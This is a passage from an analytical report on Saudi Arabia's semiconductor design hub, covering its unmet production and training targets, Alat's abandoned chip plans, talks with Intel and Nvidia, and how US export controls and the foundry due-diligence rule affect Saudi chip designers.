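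The second promise was that the hub and ACT, a Saudi card producer, would set up a company to make chips for Saudi payment cards. According to Cabral, Sherwani said the Kingdom would produce all of these chips itself by 2026. With less than a month of 2026 left, there is no public confirmation that the company exists or has made a chip. It is also unclear what Sherwani meant by producing chips. Making the silicon would require a commercial fab, which the hub's plan did not include. Packaging imported chips and mounting them in cards would be much easier, and could loosely count as local production.

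In July 2025, the month of the promised tape-out, KACST announced that it had designed and made 25 chips in its own clean rooms. It made them for training, research and development, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *KACST Manufactures 25 Advanced Electronic Chips by Saudi Talents*, so they don't count as the hub's first products. KACST researchers designed them with students from four Saudi universities under the Saudi Semiconductors Program, which is two years older than the hub.

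The prototypes are good evidence that researchers in the Kingdom can turn a design into a physical device. Unlike a research laboratory, a fabless firm has to show that a foundry can make thousands of identical chips, that nearly all of them work, and that someone will pay more for them than they cost. Asharq Al-Awsat's report also doesn't make clear whether KACST made 25 different designs or 25 chips from fewer designs.

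### Engineers

The training most relevant to the hub is an eight-month course in digital chip design that RDIA launched with the National Academy for Industry. It prepares graduates in electrical engineering, computer engineering and related subjects to join the hub's companies, according to Fast Company Middle East's *RDIA launches national initiative to strengthen Saudi Arabia’s semiconductor sector*. Fabless firms need the skills in Sherwani's training plan, which techovedas described as covering design, verification, physical layout, tape-out and RISC-V, an open processor standard that companies can use without paying to license it.

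No figures were found for how many people have completed the course or got jobs through it. If the course were the only source of engineers and had one intake a year from late 2024, each of its six intakes would need more than 800 people to reach 5,000 engineers by 2030. Universities and employers will train some of that total, so the course can be smaller, but a class of 50 or 100 would contribute only a little.

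The shared clean rooms of KACST and KAUST are a poor substitute, because they are used mainly to teach fabrication. KAUST also offers industry partners access to the equipment, which could help a company test a new sensor or material. There are no published figures for how many of the promised 500 training places a year the two institutions have filled.

### The February 2026 forum

The hub was 20 months old when the Semiconductor Forum took place in Riyadh in February 2026. Riyadh Daily's partial list of participants included Qualcomm, Lenovo, Amazon Web Services and Humain, but only two companies with a known link to the hub, Epic Semi and UltraSense. Participants said clear regulations, targeted incentives and training would be critical to attracting investment. The hub had offered much of this at its launch. In his keynote, Sherwani called for a national plan to localise the industry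 by 2030. Riyadh Daily's account of the forum gives no figures for companies opened, chips taped out or engineers hired.

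## Evidence on manufacturing, investment and US export controls

The hub left manufacturing to foreign foundries, while PIF's company Alat was responsible for bringing chip factories to the Kingdom. In June 2024 Ross Jatou, then Alat's head of semiconductors, told Bloomberg that the company planned to produce one million wafers by 2030 and that these would help generate about $10 billion in revenue.

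### Alat's chip plan and its end

Those two numbers work out to $10,000 a wafer. Foundries negotiate prices privately, so there is no official list for comparison, but wafers made on older nodes generally sell for much less. Alat may have had fairly advanced chips in mind, or it may have counted packaging and finished products in the revenue. It is unclear whether Jatou meant a million wafers a year or a million in total. A million a year would be about 83,000 a month, which is a lot for a country that had no commercial chip foundry.

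When Alat launched, its chief executive, Amit Midha, said it would make a semiconductor investment in 2024, but it never announced a plant. In April 2026 Martin, who covers Saudi Arabia for the news site Semafor, reported that PIF had dismissed Midha and that Alat had given up on chip production. According to his unnamed sources, Alat had reassigned its semiconductor team, and the spending review had also led to some layoffs. The resources Alat had intended for chips were going to a newer plan to make the Kingdom a global data centre hub.

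The sources blamed competition from other countries. Alat had tried several times to invest in chipmakers and secure agreements for plants in the Kingdom, but governments in Asia, Europe and the United States were courting the same companies after the pandemic exposed the world's dependence on Taiwan. A typical chip plant also costs tens of billions of dollars, often with large subsidies, according to Martin, so even one would have used a big share of Alat's $100 billion. Oil prices were also low before the war with Iran, and the government was already reconsidering its most expensive projects.

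Alat's spokesperson replied that its "operations, partnerships, and strategic direction remain firmly in place". The quoted reply does not mention chips, and it is compatible with Martin's report because Alat has other businesses. Alat invested $2 billion in Lenovo, which agreed to open a computer plant in Riyadh, and it has announced deals to make air conditioners and robots. Unnamed sources are weaker evidence than a company statement, but Jatou's move to MemryX two months later fits their account.

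The spending review went well beyond Alat. PIF's board approved a new five-year strategy on 15 April 2026, a week after Martin's report. According to the law firm Steptoe, the fund now separates "must-haves" from "good-to-haves" and delays the second group. PIF has cancelled contracts worth billions of dollars at Trojena, a mountain resort, and work on The Line, the planned linear city, has almost stopped.

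PIF could still pay for a chip plant if it wanted one badly enough, however. Public Investment Fund's *PIF delivers strong revenue and profit growth in 2025* (2026) reports more than $900 billion in assets and a net profit of $17 billion for 2025. Much of that wealth is tied up in companies and property. The fund's new strategy still lists advanced manufacturing and AI among its themes for investment abroad. The end of Alat's plan therefore looks more like a choice about priorities than a sign that PIF could not afford any chip project.

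The immediate effect on the hub's design firms is small because they had no Saudi plant. The effect on the longer-term plan is greater, because Alat was the obvious investor for the packaging and manufacturing partnerships that Sherwani wants. Without Alat, Saudi-owned designs will depend on foreign factories for longer.

Alat could still help as a customer. Air conditioners and robots need power chips and controllers, simple products that Saudi firms might be able to design. There is no public sign that Alat or its partners have ordered any from Saudi firms.

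### The ministry's talks with Intel and Nvidia

Abdullah Alswaha, the communications minister, has continued to raise the idea of local manufacturing. In September 2026 he spent several days in Silicon Valley, where he met Intel's Lip-Bu Tan again. They discussed "activating" the role in the Kingdom of Intel Foundry, which makes chips for other companies, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية توسع شراكات الذكاء الاصطناعي وأشباه الموصلات* (2026).

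This could mean that Intel would make Saudi-designed chips in its existing plants, package chips in the Kingdom or, most ambitiously, build a fab there. The newspaper reports no site, sum of money or date. Using existing plants would be cheapest and would help the hub's firms soonest, because a small design company needs a foundry that will take small orders. When Intel described the Saudi market a few days later in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia’s Next Challenge Is Not Computing Power* (2026), it emphasised AI applications, locally assembled servers and Saudi talent. Assembling servers is useful, but it relies on chips that someone else has designed and made.

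On the same trip, Alswaha met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to discuss speeding up the data centres that Humain, PIF's AI company, is developing with Nvidia. Al-Kinani (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem* that he also met OpenAI and Dell. In August, Humain had also been part of plans to expand the Kingdom's AI capacity with AMD and Cisco, as Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*.

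These are mostly plans to buy chips. When Humain buys a processor from Nvidia, the Kingdom gets computing power, while the design and most of the skills stay with Nvidia. A Saudi fabless firm may own no powerful computers, but it owns a design that it can sell many times. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026) starts its case for the Kingdom as a centre of AI investment with reliable energy and vast land. Both matter a great deal to data centres but hardly at all to chip design firms, which need experienced engineers.

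In a meeting more relevant to the hub, Alswaha asked Mamoon Hamid of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins about investing more in Saudi AI and deep technology companies and bringing the firm's portfolio companies to the Kingdom. The hub's larger funding plans require private money of this kind, but Al-Eqtisadiah reported no commitment.

### Licences for Humain's AI chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides when exporting powerful AI chips to a country requires a licence. It sorts countries into groups, including D:5, which contains China, and D:4, which covers countries it has missile technology concerns about. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, and no rule moving it out has come to light.

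In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the most powerful chips anywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. But it had still not legally rescinded the rule by July 2026, according to *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) by the law firm Covington & Burling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now enforces the licence requirement only for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with exceptions for some allies, and for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

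Humain therefore needs US permission for its largest purchases. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised it to buy chips with computing power equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, then Nvidia's most advanced. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), received permission for the same amount.

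The two countries' positions have since diverged. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5, a group with far better access to US technology. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, now allows the UAE government and approved companies to get advanced AI chips without a licence. However, G42 will lose its automatic access on 6 April 2027 unless it becomes a US company by then, and most other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. The rule gives Humain no comparable access.

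### The foundry rule

US controls affect a chip designer at a different point, when it asks a foundry to make its chip. BIS can regulate a factory in Taiwan because the factory uses American technology, software and tools. Until 2025, foundries relied heavily on what customers told them about a chip's performance, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* from the think tank CSIS. BIS worried that Chinese companies would use intermediaries and shell companies to order AI chips under false descriptions.

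*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for chip foundries. If a foundry makes a logic chip on a 16- or 14-nanometre node or below, or with a non-planar transistor (one whose structure rises above the silicon surface), BIS presumes that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. The foundry must treat it as one unless someone can rebut the presumption.

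There are three ways to do so:

- The designer is on BIS's list of approved designers, or qualifies as an "authorised" designer because of where it has its headquarters.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted places, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a BIS list gives the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI processors, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

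The rule is still in force. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) amended it to extend the deadline for designers to apply for approved status from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer that relies on its location for authorised status will also need to have applied for approval, and its authorised status will end 180 days after the designer applies.

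A company with its headquarters in Saudi Arabia cannot be an authorised designer, because that status is open only to designers based in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 and A:5. A:1 consists of most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of arms and sensitive technology. Saudi Arabia is not a member of the Arrangement, and it is not in A:5 either. The UAE is now in A:5, so on a plain reading of the two rules, a designer based in Abu Dhabi could qualify.

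The Saudi company can still apply to become an approved designer. It would have to show that it has designed chips or has credible plans to, and officials would consider its ownership, its record on export controls and its home country's controls. If refused, it could apply again or seek an ordinary licence. But the first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Intel, so a start-up with no finished chip would be an unusual addition. Even with approval, the company would still need a licence to ship Saudi Arabia any chip that exceeds the performance limits.

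For most small firms, the transistor count is the easier route. The foundry can calculate it without seeing the design, by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors the node can fit into a square millimetre. If the node fits 30 million, a chip of 100 square millimetres would count as three billion transistors, a tenth of the limit. A Saudi designer without approved status could have that chip made at 16 nanometres, as long as the foundry or a listed packager attested to the count.

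The rule would not cover most of the chips that Sherwani described in 2024. An electricity meter's controller, for example, can use a node older than 16 nanometres, with flat transistors. Power chips like those Rimal designs are not advanced logic. The limits matter more for Epic Semi's planned processor for large language models. If Epic makes it powerful enough for a data centre, the chip will probably need an advanced node and may exceed 30 billion transistors, and a Saudi headquarters would then be a disadvantage.

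The US rules give some of the companies the hub has recruited a reason to keep their headquarters outside Saudi Arabia. MemryX, Kneron and Movandi are headquartered in the United States and EdgeCortix in Japan, so all four can qualify as authorised designers for now. A company that moved its headquarters to Riyadh would lose that status. The hub's aim of bringing in foreign companies therefore fits the rules better than its aim of creating Saudi companies that design advanced chips.

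BIS's limited enforcement makes the rule somewhat less restrictive. BIS currently enforces the licence requirement for shipments to Saudi Arabia but not for shipments to Malaysia, where a foundry in Taiwan might send a Saudi company's chips for packaging. A foundry may still refuse a doubtful order, because a small new customer is rarely worth the legal risk.

### Design software

US controls on chip design software have so far focused on China and on the most advanced transistors. In 2022 BIS added to its control list software made specifically for designing "gate-all-around" transistors, which foundries use at around 3 nanometres and below. In 2025 it required licences for sales of chip design software to China, but lifted the requirement within weeks. A Saudi firm working on an older node does not need gate-all-around software, and no US rule appears to target ordinary design software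 in the Kingdom.

The dependence is still a risk. Design firms usually rent their software for a fixed period, and the vendor sends a digital key that unlocks it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security noted in January 2025 that it had clarified its controls on certain keys of this kind the month before. If the US ever extended its software controls to Saudi Arabia, a company could be unable to renew its tools halfway through a design. Such controls can change quickly, as they did in 2025 when the US imposed them on China and soon lifted them.

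### Between Washington and Beijing

In 2024, when US officials were pressing the Kingdom to choose between American and Chinese technology, Alat's head said the fund would divest from China if the US asked, Bloomberg reported. Alat nevertheless has a deal to make surveillance equipment with a Chinese company that the US has banned, and PIF opened offices in Beijing and Shanghai in 2025. The Kingdom seems to be trying to keep both relationships while giving the US priority in AI chips.

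The rules make this harder for companies with Chinese owners. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. Sellers must therefore check who owns a customer as well as where it is, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). A Chinese-owned design firm in Riyadh would face this check when buying AI processors. It would face a worse problem as a designer, because BIS does not let companies with a Chinese parent become authorised or approved designers. A hub that wanted 50 companies quickly might recruit in China, but those companies would be largely limited to simple chips.

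The BIS rules on AI chips do not stop a Saudi firm such as Rimal from ordering simple power chips in China. Such an order could still become awkward if US officials raised it while Humain was seeking more licences.

Saudi Arabia was also slower than its neighbours to join Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips. In January 2026, Qatar and the UAE had signed up but Saudi Arabia had not. US official Jacob Helberg said he had held a first round of talks with Riyadh that week, according to Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*. By the summit in June, the initiative had grown to 35 countries. The Gulf signatories named in Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) do not include Saudi Arabia.

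*Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026) describes 35 nations signing the summit's statement, which may not be the same as full membership. No announcement has come to light that Saudi Arabia has joined since June. Joining would be a useful political signal, but it would not by itself make a Saudi company an authorised designer. For that, BIS would have to change Saudi Arabia's country group, as it did for the UAE.

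### Is design the right place to start?

MEED counted $833 million of semiconductor projects across the region, about 4% of the cost of a single $20 billion fab. This supports the view that the Gulf is not a serious competitor in chip manufacturing.

It is much weaker evidence about design. A fabless firm with 20 engineers needs an office and computers, so it would barely show up in a list of projects even if it did well. The Gulf states' preference for design and assembly would also keep the total low, even if their plans worked.

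The war has made it harder to attract factories. Iranian drones and missiles damaged several Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, according to the Arab News commentary *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* (2026). They also hit petrochemical and metals plants around the Gulf, and Martin reports that people now question whether the region can safely host advanced manufacturing. Alat retreated before the war, but the attacks make it less likely that a foreign chipmaker will take its place.

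Chip design is less exposed to the war than manufacturing because a company can keep copies of its files abroad and move its engineers to another city, while a fab and its equipment have to stay where they are. The war could still hurt the hub by making it harder to recruit the experienced foreigners it needs to train Saudis. Data centres, where Alat's chip money is now going, face the same physical risk as a fab.

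Jobs are another reason to favour chip design. Steptoe points out that Saudi Arabia has 37.8 million people, far more than its Gulf neighbours, and has to direct much more of its investment than they do to domestic firms that can employ its citizens. A design firm spends much of its money on engineers, whereas a large data centre costs billions of dollars and needs relatively few staff once it is running. If the government looks for savings, the hub could therefore be less likely to be cut than a chip factory, provided its companies hire Saudis.

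Experience elsewhere suggests that building a chip design industry will be slow. Even Malaysia, which has far more engineers and suppliers than Saudi Arabia, has no more than about 30 design companies. No results from its programme to support them have come to light, so it is not yet clear from Malaysia's experience whether public money speeds up growth. There also appears to be no detailed think tank study of the Saudi hub or of chip design in the Gulf, so most public assessment comes from journalists, law firms and the people running the programmes.
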